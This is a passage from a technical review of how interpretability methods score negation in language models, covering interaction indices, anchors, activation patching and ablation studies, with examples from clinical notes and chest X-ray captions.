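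The best-known example of contextual decomposition comes from a second LSTM, trained on Yelp reviews. The phrase "used to be my favorite" is negative, though "favorite" is a strongly positive word. Four other methods, including integrated gradients and leave-one-out, scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, which is how most people would explain the phrase. "Used to be" is a cue for time rather than negation, and it puts "favorite" in the past much as "history of" does with "asthma".

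The other methods could also be right about "favorite". In a sentence with "used to be", the word may well make the review more negative, and leave-one-out measures that effect. Contextual decomposition measures the word's contribution without its neighbours, which is closer to what a reader expects a word's colour to mean. It isn't necessarily more accurate in general, though. In the arithmetic tests by Arras and colleagues, it placed only about half of the relevance on the two numbers that mattered in a subtraction.

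The method also depends on the details of the LSTM. Janizek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they saw no straightforward way to extend it to the attention layers of transformers. However, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper that uses it to find circuits inside transformers.

### Scores for pairs

Pair scores don't have to depend on the type of network. Take two words, i and j, and a set T of other words that are already in the text. The joint effect of i and j is

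δ(T) = f(T with both) − f(T with i) − f(T with j) + f(T)

This is zero if neither word changes the effect of the other. For "no" and "pneumonia" in the toy model, it is 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1.

In a longer text, δ can change with T, so a single score has to average over the possibilities. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed, does this by adding the words in every possible order, as for Shapley values. In the version for pairs, called order 2, a single word's score is just its effect on the empty text. A pair's score is the average of δ(T), where T contains the words that come before both members of the pair. For a text of d words this works out as

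score of a pair = (2/d) × sum over all T of δ(T) / (number of ways to choose t words from d − 1)

where t is the number of words in T. The scores of all the words and pairs together are complete.

These are the scores for the note "No pneumonia, effusion" and the models that had identical Shapley values.

| Score for | Wide scope | Narrow scope | Mirror image of narrow scope | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
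| pneumonia | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| effusion | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| no | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| no + pneumonia | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| no + effusion | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the single scores, the pair scores show which findings "no" affects in each model. It cancels both findings equally in the wide-scope model, affects only the pneumonia in the narrow-scope model, affects only the effusion in the mirror image of that model, and affects neither in the additive model. None of these models combines more than two words at a time, so the table is enough to calculate the output for every shorter version of the note.

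Pair scores also show that "not" and "without" matter in the double negative "not without pain", where each had a Shapley value of 0. The model in that example outputs 1 if a report denies pain, so it outputs 0 for "pain" alone, 1 when either cue is added and 0 when both are. With "pain" as the baseline, each cue scores +1 on its own and the pair scores 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues computed pair scores on a hundred film-review sentences for a convolutional network, an older type of model that looks for patterns in short runs of words. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the negation's interaction score was 0.778 of the total change in output. They think a network needs fixing if negation doesn't show up as an interaction. That is reasonable when the output is wrong too, but averaging can also hide an interaction that is positive in some contexts and negative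 in others.

Because the exact calculation was too slow, they first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words and then scored pairs among those. This shortcut is risky for negation. Integrated gradients would give both cues in "not without pain" a score of 0, so the program could discard them before scoring them as a pair, which would have revealed their effect.

### "This movie was not bad"

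Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues introduced, applies integrated gradients twice. Integrated gradients gives word i a score that depends on the whole text. One can treat that score as if it were the output of a model, and ask how much word j contributed to it:

score of i and j = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ, with the second derivative taken at b + αβ(x − b)

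Here x is the text, b is the baseline, and α and β are positions along the path between them. The second derivative measures how much a small change in one word alters the effect of the other. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the sharp corners with smooth curves before computing the scores, which doesn't require retraining the network.

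Two models trained on the same film reviews disagreed about the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, the method found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", although "bad" by itself was negative. In the convolutional network, it found mostly negative interactions, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad".

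The outputs alone show that only DistilBERT classified the sentence correctly. The pair scores suggest that this may be because DistilBERT combined "not" with the word it negates and the other network didn't. If the words were mostly neutral or negative by themselves, a positive interaction should appear somewhere in the sentence, since complete scores have to add up to a positive total. The interaction's location, between "not" and "bad", is more informative. But this is only one sentence, and testing a few variants, such as "this movie was not good", would have made the explanation more convincing.

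Integrated Hessians, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the continuous counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index, can divide the credit quite differently from that index. For "no pneumonia" in the toy model, the second derivative is −1 and the double integral of αβ is 1/4, so the score is −1/4. The method counts each pair once in each direction, for a total of −1/2. Completeness then leaves 3/4 for "pneumonia" and −1/4 for "no". Janizek and colleagues interpret these numbers as the words' main effects after subtracting all interactions, but "no" has no effect by itself in this model. The Shapley-Taylor scores of 1 for "pneumonia", 0 for "no" and −1 for the pair describe the model more simply.

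### "No increase in effusion"

In a phrase like "no increase in effusion", the "no" doesn't negate the finding. A radiologist who writes this usually means that there is an effusion and it hasn't grown. NegEx handles such pseudo-negations with a list. A model that has learned to interpret the phrase must combine three elements ("no", "increase" and "effusion"), and scores for pairs are poorly suited to showing this because each score covers only two of them.

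Let e stand for "effusion", n for "no" and i for "increase in". A model that handles all the combinations correctly is

f = e − ne + nie

The model outputs 1 for "effusion", 0 for "no effusion", 1 for "increase in effusion" and 1 for "no increase in effusion". The Shapley-Taylor index can score single words only (order 1, the ordinary Shapley values), words and pairs (order 2), or groups of up to three words (order 3).

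| Score for | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| effusion | +5/6 | +1 | +1 |
| no | −1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| increase in | +1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| no + effusion | – | −2/3 | −1 |
| no + increase in | – | +1/3 | 0 |
| increase in + effusion | – | +1/3 | 0 |
| all three | – | – | +1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At order 2, the method scores no group larger than a pair, so it gives a third of the three-word effect of +1 to each pair. The pair "no" and "effusion" has a joint effect of −1 when "increase in" is missing and 0 when it is present. "Increase in" comes before both of the other elements in a third of all orders, so the average is −2/3. This is the strongest pair in the table, and a reader would probably conclude that the model had negated the effusion, even though "no" has no effect on the output in the actual phrase.

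A different model can have the same order-2 scores. The formula e − 2/3 ne + 1/3 ni + 1/3 ie also outputs 1 for the full phrase, but it outputs 1/3 for "no effusion", where the correct model outputs 0. Scores for pairs therefore have the same weakness as scores for single words. Order-3 scores solve the problem for this phrase, but some other phrase will need order 4.

Other indices divide the three-word effect differently. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) recommend the Banzhaf index in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. It averages δ(T) over all possible T with equal weight, giving the pair "no" and "effusion" −1/2 and each of the other two pairs +1/2. (In one of their examples, Patel and colleagues give a pair the whole three-word effect, but their formula gives it half.) The older Shapley interaction index produces the same three numbers. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley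 interaction index inflates interactions, since three shares of 1/2 add up to more than the effect being shared.

The Banzhaf index still has two useful properties. First, its pair scores are the pair coefficients in the formula that best fits the model's outputs on all versions of the text, when the formula has a term for every word and every pair. This makes it the natural extension of LIME with equal weights. Second, its scores are consistent when programs split words differently. If one program keeps "isn't" whole and another splits it into "is" and "n't", the scores of the two pieces add up to the score of the whole, which is not true of Shapley values.

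### Lists and direction

Doctors often deny several symptoms at once, as in "no fever, chills or cough". Suppose a model outputs 1 if the text asserts at least one symptom. This rule has 14 terms when written as a sum of products, because any one symptom is enough to trigger it and "no" applies to all three. With ten symptoms, it would have 2,046.

At order 2, each symptom in the three-item list scores +1 and "no" scores 0. "No" and "fever" have a pair score of −1/2, but so do "fever" and "chills". The first score reflects negation, while the second only means that a second symptom adds nothing once the alarm is on. Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in DistilBERT, where several negative adjectives about one film interacted positively because each additional adjective mattered less. A strong pair score therefore isn't enough to identify a negation, even when it has the expected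 sign.

Most of this difficulty disappears if the output concerns one finding at a time. If a model answers only whether the patient has a fever, the list has just one pair, "no" and "fever", with a score of −1.

Pair scores also don't show which word acts on the other. In "no pneumonia", "no" acts on "pneumonia", but the pair gets only one score. Integrated Hessians computes a score for each direction, but the two are always equal. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) instead draw a graph with arrows between words. They report that it identified influential words better than earlier interaction methods on two sets of reviews. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) similarly uses a score that depends on which word is already present.

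This works for the toy model. Adding "no" to "pneumonia" changes the output by −1, while adding "pneumonia" to "no" changes nothing, so the arrow goes from "no" to "pneumonia". It is less helpful for "not bad". Suppose a model gives "not" and "bad" −1 each and "not bad" +1. Adding either word to the other then changes the output by +2, so the numbers don't show which word is the cue. This may not matter much for clinical text, because a list like NegEx's already identifies most cues. Usually the remaining task is to determine which finding a cue goes with, and a symmetric score can be used for that.

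### Reducing the cost

The ten-word X-ray line has 45 pairs of words, while a 500-word discharge summary has 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. Exact interaction scores, like exact Shapley values, require the model's output on every subset of the words, as *TT-FSI* (2026) notes for one of the newer indices.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid most of this work by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, uses a Fourier transform to write the model's output on every masked version of a text as a sum with one term for each group of words. Each term is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of its words is masked. If nearly all the terms are close to zero, a program can find the large ones without checking every group. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from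 noisy signals, and decodes the large terms from the model's outputs.

Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to texts with about 1,000 inputs, while earlier interaction methods could handle about 20. On long texts, its formula predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked versions up to 20% better than single-word methods did. In one example, a version of DistilBERT rated the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" positive. Single-word methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which looks odd for "fails". SPEX scored the two words as a pair, so a reader can see that the model treated them as a double negative.

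Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle in which a runaway trolley heads *away* from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", and they suggest that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. If so, it had overlooked the word "away", which reverses the situation, much as a model can overlook a "no".

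SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on randomly masked versions of the text, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's answers, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to describe the model's behaviour on a film review of several hundred words.

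The trees work well because the large interactions tend to be nested. If a group of words has a large term, the same group with one word removed usually has one too. This follows partly from the way Butler and colleagues write the sum, though they present it as an observation about language models. Any simple negation would look nested in their form. For example, the toy model p(1 − n) contains a single interaction, but their form gives it four terms of equal size: one for the pair, one for each word and a constant.

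Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also use decision trees in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, but compute Shapley or Banzhaf interactions from them exactly and much faster. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets. It can also correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction for texts with fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is much larger than d^(k−1), where d is the number of inputs and k is the size of the largest group. For a three-part pseudo-negation in a 300-word note, that means far more than 90,000 runs. Without the correction, the method takes little computation, but the scores describe the trees and may not match the model.

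A less obvious problem with judging these methods by how well they predict the output on random masks is that a formula can count as almost perfectly faithful without showing what a negation applies to. If the alarm model reads a note that denies ten symptoms, and the program masks each word with a probability of one half, the chance that all ten symptoms disappear is 1 in 1,024. In almost every masked version some symptom remains, and the alarm depends only on whether "no" is still there. A formula that includes "no" and none of the symptoms would therefore explain about 99.8% of the variation in the output.

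Checking only scope avoids most of the computation. Measuring the joint effect of one cue and one finding in the finished text takes four runs: the full text, the text without the cue, the text without the finding, and the text without both. A note with 30 cues and 50 findings needs fewer than 1,600 runs, and far fewer if one pairs cues only with findings in the same sentence. On "no increase in effusion", this gives "no" and "effusion" a joint effect of 0, which is correct. But on the three-symptom list, the alarm model would also give 0 for "no" and "fever", since the other symptoms keep the alarm on when "fever" is gone. Here too, it is better to ask about one finding at a time.

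### Do interactions follow grammar?

If language models work out scope through grammar, words with a close grammatical connection should interact more. Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, found that interaction correlated with grammatical closeness in autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it. They also found interactions within idioms, whose meaning doesn't follow from their separate words, in both autoregressive models and models like BERT that fill in missing words.

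*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes experiments on GPT-2 and BERT. It used the four-run calculation, replacing words with padding, and measured grammatical distance as the number of links between two words in a dependency parse. After allowing for the distance between the words in the text, it reported a strong correlation with grammar in BERT but not in GPT-2, which is nearly the reverse of the later conclusion. The choice of model or method evidently affects the answer, so the result is suggestive at best.

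Plain distance had the largest effect in the 2024 experiments. Interactions weakened steadily as the two words moved further from each other and from the word being predicted. That could be a problem for long lists of denied symptoms, where the last item may be a dozen words from its "no". Neither version examines negation separately, and the 2024 scores have no sign, so they couldn't distinguish a word that cancels another from one that strengthens it. A direct test would use labelled clinical sentences to compare how strongly "no" interacts with findings inside and outside its scope at the same distance.

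### Rules instead of scores

Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, replaces scores with a rule. An anchor is a set of words that, as long as they remain in place, almost always keeps the model's prediction the same, whatever happens to the rest of the text. LIME's score for "not" changed sign between two film-review sentences, whereas Anchors gives the rules that "not" with "bad" means positive and "not" with "good" means negative. The algorithm also looks for rules that cover as many texts as possible, according to the documentation of Alibi, a software library that includes the method. In a user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new examples more precisely and with less effort than people who saw word scores.

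Anchors can reveal scope, but not reliably. If each model raises an alarm when its output is above 0, none raises one for the full text of the earlier note, "No pneumonia, effusion". In the narrow-scope model, "no" isn't enough to prevent an alarm, because "no, effusion" has an output of 0.5. The shortest anchor is "no" with "pneumonia", which is the right pair. In the wide-scope model, "no" prevents an alarm whatever else is in the note, so the anchor is just "no". The additive model has the same anchor, even though it doesn't represent scope.

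The method does better than pair scores on "no increase in effusion". There, "increase in" and "effusion" together guarantee an output of 1 with or without "no", so the anchor leaves out "no". A reader would correctly conclude that the model didn't treat the effusion as absent.

These examples are small enough to check by hand, but on real text a program has to test each candidate rule on many altered versions, and the result depends on how it alters them. The Alan Turing Institute lists the amount of sampling among the method's limitations, and warns that the method may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too high. An anchor describes the model's behaviour only near one text. The rule "no" with "pneumonia" could hold for every altered version of a short note and fail on a longer report, where "no" is in a different sentence from "pneumonia".

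## How language models compute negation internally

Most of the methods described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs and ignore the calculations in between. Anyone with a copy of the model can also examine those calculations, and several recent studies have done so to trace how "not" affects an answer and why it sometimes has no effect.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word and updates the lists layer by layer. Llama 3.1-8B, which several of these studies use, has 32 layers. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier words to later ones. A small network called an MLP then transforms each word's list separately. The model uses the list at the final position to choose the next word. A "not" can therefore change the answer only if attention carries its effect to that position, directly or through other words.

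### Three ways to look inside a model

*Activation patching* uses a minimal pair to find which parts of a network carry the effect of a word such as "not". A researcher runs the model on "What is the capital of Spain?" and saves its internal numbers. The researcher then runs it on "What is not the capital of Spain?", but replaces the numbers in one part of the network with those saved from the same part in the first run. If the answer moves back towards "Madrid", that part was carrying some of the effect of "not".

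*Attention ablation* switches off chosen heads to see what the model does without them. The simplest method sets their output to zero, but this can give later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, much as deleting words can leave a text no doctor would write. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead allows the final position to attend only to itself and to a meaningless marker at the start of the text. The models already placed 64% to 80% of their attention there, so this restriction should disrupt them less than zeroing their output would.

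The *logit lens* shows which words a layer's output makes more or less likely. A model's last step turns the list of numbers at the final position into a score for every word in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies this step to the output of an earlier layer. It is quick, but an earlier layer's output doesn't always translate into anything meaningful.

Patching and ablation can show that a component affects the output, but interpreting the effect is harder. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) examined a small model from 2019 and found that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 mattered most for negation. Switching off random heads had almost no effect. Switching off the important heads raised the study's negation score on sentences built from a template, which they interpret as weaker handling of negation. On more natural sentences it lowered the score,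 but only from 0.762 to 0.755.

The score is the log probability of a word after the affirmative text minus its log probability after the negated text. Al Mofael and colleagues count any positive score as a failure, but it isn't clear that a higher score is worse. If the word is "Paris" and the negated text is "The capital of France is not", a good model should make "Paris" less likely, which produces a positive score. The study is reasonable evidence that these heads influence the output, but weak evidence about whether they help with negation.

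### How often current models fail

Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated their original answer to 37% to 71% of negated questions. This failure rate depends heavily on the type of question. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer to 26% of the questions in one set about photographs and 65% in a set about invented people and places. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 39% and 68%.

When the models changed their answer, the new one was of the right type 87% to 98% of the time, such as another city instead of Madrid. The models also tended to give the same answer to many negated questions of a given type, and they repeated the original answer more often when it was also their most common one. If a model usually answers such questions with "Paris", it will probably have trouble with "What is not the capital of France?"

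The best models' failures on the capital questions don't reflect a general inability to handle "not". *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked what followed under four precise definitions of "not". GPT-5.6 Sol and the same Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question in the main test correctly. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the definition.

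Smaller and older models also fail on more ordinary tasks. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) asked models whether statements contained false or unsupported claims, then asked again after inserting a "not" that reversed the correct answer. Three open models did worse with the "not" in 17 of 18 comparisons. On dialogues, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 78% to 45%. If it had ignored the "not", it would have kept its original answers and scored 22%, so its actual score is about halfway between that and its score on the original statements.

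### A correct calculation that loses to a shortcut

Zhou and colleagues studied what happens inside a model when it gets a negation wrong. They used 162 questions, each worded in four ways, for a total of 648 prompts of the form "X that is not Y is", such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each prompt had a matching version without the negation, and each pair had two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog". A model counted as correct if it gave the right candidate the higher score.

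The experiments used six open base models with roughly seven billion parameters each. Base models are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Correct without negation | Correct with negation | Pairs that shifted the right way | Correct with negation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
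| Qwen 3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Accuracy was near 50%, about what guessing between two candidates would give, even though the negation correctly moved the model's preference away from "frog" and towards "dog" in over 95% of pairs. The shift was often too small to change the answer.

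In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, Zhou and colleagues traced the correct part of the calculation through three stages:

1. In the early layers, attention carries "not" to the phrase it negates. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the numbers at "amphibian" whether the prompt was negated. This shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries a representation of the whole negated phrase to the final position. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers switched off Llama's attention around layer 14. The logit lens showed that these layers promoted "solid" when the phrase was "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".
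3. In later layers, MLPs strengthen answers that fit this representation. For operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

Zhou and colleagues call this process *construction*, because the model builds a concept of "not Y" and then selects answers that match it. The alternative is *suppression*, in which the model starts from animals in general and demotes the amphibians. They found signs of both. The middle layers promoted at least one word related to "not Y" in over 80% of examples and demoted at least one word related to Y in over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part.

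I would be cautious about that conclusion.

A language model judged which words were related. It was given ten words from each of nine layers, so it had about 90 chances per example to find a related word. This applies to both counts, but suppression may also be harder to recognise. When the researchers inspected individual components in later layers, the words those components suppressed were mostly uninterpretable.

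The wrong answers come from attention in later layers, which links "amphibian" to "frog" regardless of the "not", a pattern Zhou and colleagues call a shortcut. Switching off attention at the final position from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69% (last column of the table). The gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy. About a third of the answers remained wrong, so late attention can't be the only problem.

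The shortcut seems to form early in training. Across OLMo 2's training checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts first dropped steeply and then partly recovered, whereas random guessing would have kept it near 50%.

### Weaker recall and a favourite substitute

Yoon and colleagues studied negated questions whose original answer, the one that is correct without "not", isn't in the text. For example, "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't include the word "Madrid", so the model has to recall it from "Spain" and "capital". They worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a model trained to follow instructions, and traced only cases in which it successfully changed its answer when "not" was added.

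They patched the attention between particular groups of words, four layers at a time, and measured each path's share of the shift from the old answer to the new one.

| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| "not" directly to the final position | – | 1.3% |
| "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "the capital of" to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
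| other words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |

The shares come from separate experiments, so they needn't add up to 100%. They still show that "not" has little direct effect on the output and acts mostly by changing what other words contribute.

By the middle layers, negation changes the numbers at the final position in much the same way for every question. Subtracting this average change brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The change therefore seems to be a general instruction to answer differently, without specifying the new answer. The later layers then respond in three ways:

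- Some heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain MLP neurons promote a favoured alternative such as "Paris".

Restoring five heads and 256 neurons to their values without negation undid 35% of the shift, compared with 2% for randomly chosen components. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the neurons' response to negation, the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.3 and that of the alternative fell by 1.1, so the neurons favor the alternative mainly by making the original answer less likely.

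When the model fails, the same changes occur but are weaker. One head reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when the model repeated its answer. Artificially strengthening the changes corrected some failures, but the model still repeated its answer in 58% of the cases it had originally failed.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the remaining problem to suppression that is too weak to overcome a strongly supported answer. This fits their finding that confident models repeat themselves more. However, in all four models they examined, the relevant heads supported the original answer no more strongly in failures than in successes, so something else must explain much of the link between confidence and repetition.

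### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two studies agree more than the labels "construction" and "suppression" suggest. In both, "not" first changes the representations of other words, and attention in the middle layers then passes the result to the final position. Both find that models promote new answers and weaken old ones. They differ over which process matters more and why models fail at negation.

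The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Because "not a gas" has familiar alternatives, a model can form a concept like "solid" before it computes any particular answer. There is no natural opposite for "not the capital of Spain", so the model has to avoid an answer it would normally recall, and a study of such prompts is more likely to find weaker recall.

The two studies also used different measures. Zhou and colleagues counted how many examples contained a related word, while Yoon and colleagues measured how far the answer moved. A count doesn't show the size of an effect, so suppression could appear in only a third of examples and still determine the answer in those.

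The influence of the models is harder to judge. The main analyses used different model families, and one study used base models while the other used instruction-tuned models. Both studies used Llama 3.1-8B, in different versions, but Yoon and colleagues got some of their weakest results from it. Subtracting the average change at layer 24 restored the original answer in 42% of cases in Gemma 3 12B, up from 5%, but had almost no effect in Llama. Llama responded most at layer 13, so the mechanism may be elsewhere in that model.

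The two explanations for failure may describe the same thing. A late head that still retrieves "Madrid" from "Spain" is a weakly suppressed head in one account and a shortcut in the other. Running both sets of prompts through one model with the same measurements would help settle this, but neither study does so.

### Using the findings in training

*NAST* applies the tracing approach to vision-language models. It adapts a method that Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt used in 2024 to locate negation in CLIP, a general-purpose model that scores how well a text matches an image. *NAST* also starts from CLIP but uses chest X-rays and 5,013 pairs of captions such as "There is severe edema" and "There is no edema".

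The method runs CLIP on the correct caption, but replaces the numbers at one layer and word with those from the wrong caption. The effect of that replacement is

effect = (score of correct caption − score after replacement) / (score of correct caption − score of wrong caption)

If the correct caption scores 0.30, the wrong one 0.20 and the patched one 0.26, the effect is 0.04/0.10, or 40%. The largest effects were in the first four layers of CLIP's text encoder. They dropped sharply in the next layer, then grew again at the marker that ends the text, where CLIP collects its summary of the sentence. One caption has "severe" where the other has "no", so some of the measured effect could come from severity rather than negation.

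NAST then fine-tunes the model and uses the effects to decide how much each layer may change:

weight of a layer = [(its effect − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)]^β

With β = 0.5, a layer with an effect halfway between the smallest and the largest gets about 71% of the full update, and the layer with the smallest effect doesn't change. The training captions negate locations and severities as well as whole findings. In the main test, the model had to pick the correct description of an X-ray from about five to seven candidates.

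| Model | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 24.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.9% |
| NegBench, an earlier negation-trained CLIP | 48.7% |
| NAST | 55.6% |
| NAST with β = 0.1 | 53.8% |
| NegBench retrained on a subset of NAST's data | 52.1% |
| NAST trained on the same subset | 54.3% |

NAST training clearly worked, shrinking the gap between affirmative and negated descriptions from 15.4 percentage points to 2.8 on a separate test. But the layer weights seem to account for only a small part of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning isn't a fair test of the weights because it left out the training examples with several competing descriptions. When NegBench used the same data as NAST, the two differed by only 2.2 points. With β = 0.1, most layers get nearly equal weights, and accuracy falls by just 1.8 points. A version of NAST with exactly equal weights would have been a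 more direct comparison.

Yoon and colleagues also used their diagnosis to design a training method. The method amplifies the change that negation already causes in a model's output until another answer overtakes the original, with a larger margin required when the model was more confident in its original answer. After this training, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer to 97% of negated questions from the benchmark used in training, up from 58%, and to 85% of those from other benchmarks, up from 47%. Its average score on general tests barely changed.

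Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers raised these rates just as much, but it made the model rely heavily on stock answers. On the benchmark used in training, the most common answer in each category made up about 92% of the model's responses. A model can therefore pass a test of whether its answer changes by learning a stock reply. The better method needs only the model's outputs, so its success doesn't confirm the account of the model's internals that inspired it.

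### What this means for word scores

A negation cue acts largely through other words, which matters for only some attribution methods. When leave-one-out deletes "not", it also removes the word's effect on "the capital of" and everything that follows. Shapley values and integrated gradients also measure changes to the input, so they include these indirect effects.

A method that scores words by how much attention they receive from the final position could miss most of the effect of "not", because the numbers at "amphibian" already reflect it by the middle layers. In a clinical model that works the same way, a display of these scores could colour "pneumonia" strongly and leave "No" grey, even though the model had handled the negation correctly. The fault, one of three that could make a display misleading, would then lie in the method.

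A low score on "not" can also be faithful, as when Claude Sonnet 5 answers "Madrid" with or without the word. How low the score should be depends on which output the method explains. Suppose a model's raw score for "frog" exceeds its score for "dog" by 8 in the affirmative prompt and by 4 in the negated one. In raw scores, "not" has halved the lead. But if the scores are converted into probabilities for a choice between the two words, "frog" falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%. The model responded to "not", but the response hardly affected its choice. A display should therefore state which measure it uses, especially since Zhou and colleagues found that models often respond in the right direction even when they answer wrongly.

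A score near zero could mean that the model never processed the negation, or that it did and a shortcut overrode the result. Neither score can distinguish these cases, which may need different repairs, but internal methods such as ablation can help. Ablation would also be a stronger test of a retrained chest X-ray model than the small rise in the score of "no" that Vu and Sheshappanavar reported.

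The prompts in these studies generally contain only one thing to negate, so they can't show whether a model would attach "no" to the right one of two findings. Patching could test this directly. A researcher could run a model on the X-ray line with and without "No evidence of", then copy the activations at "pneumonia" from the run without the phrase into the run with it. If the model had attached the negation to the right finding, its probability of pneumonia should rise and its probability of effusion should stay about the same.

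### Scope, other forms of negation and long records

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, come closest to studying scope internally. They gave two open models ten worked examples of a task and extracted a set of internal numbers that summarised the task. They then inserted those numbers into a run without examples to see whether the model would still do the task. When the task was to find the negation cue, this worked on up to 90% of the sentences that GPT-J had handled correctly with examples, and 80% for Qwen3-4B. When the task was to find the scope, it worked on 0% to 50%, depending on the model and the answer format.

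One possible reason is that a scope usually contains several words, which makes the answer harder to produce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the inserted numbers also had little effect when GPT-J only had to name the last word of the scope. Marking a scope on request is a different task from using it, so a model might apply "no" to the right finding without having a compact internal summary of how to mark scopes.

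Less is known about negation without an obvious "not". Zhou and colleagues leave out words like "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody", and Yoon and colleagues cover only "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Clinical notes also express negation with "denies", "afebrile" and "lungs clear". Some evidence suggests that results for "not" won't carry over to these forms. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly when the same negation appeared as a prefix rather than as "not".

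In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) collected sentences with 214 different cues, from "uncomfortable" to "no longer", and trained models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. They then tested BERT on questions about passages with negations. Training on negative prefixes and suffixes raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training on single words such as "not" raised it to 48.3%. The gains are small, but they suggest that the most studied cues aren't the most useful for training.

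Long patient records pose a further problem because the negation is in the notes, perhaps thousands of words before the question and among dozens of other denials. Some of the questions that Yoon and colleagues used come with supporting documents, but the negation is always in the question. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-4o-mini did poorly on clinical guidelines, especially with double negatives and complex ways of saying that a treatment doesn't work. That study didn't examine the model's internals, so it can't show whether the model lost the negation partway through its computation or overrode it at the end.

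The detailed results here come from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Patching and ablation require access to a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers don't have for Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6. A hospital can compare these models' answers to minimal pairs, but only the companies that run them can trace how they compute those answers.

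## Hedged, past and hypothetical findings

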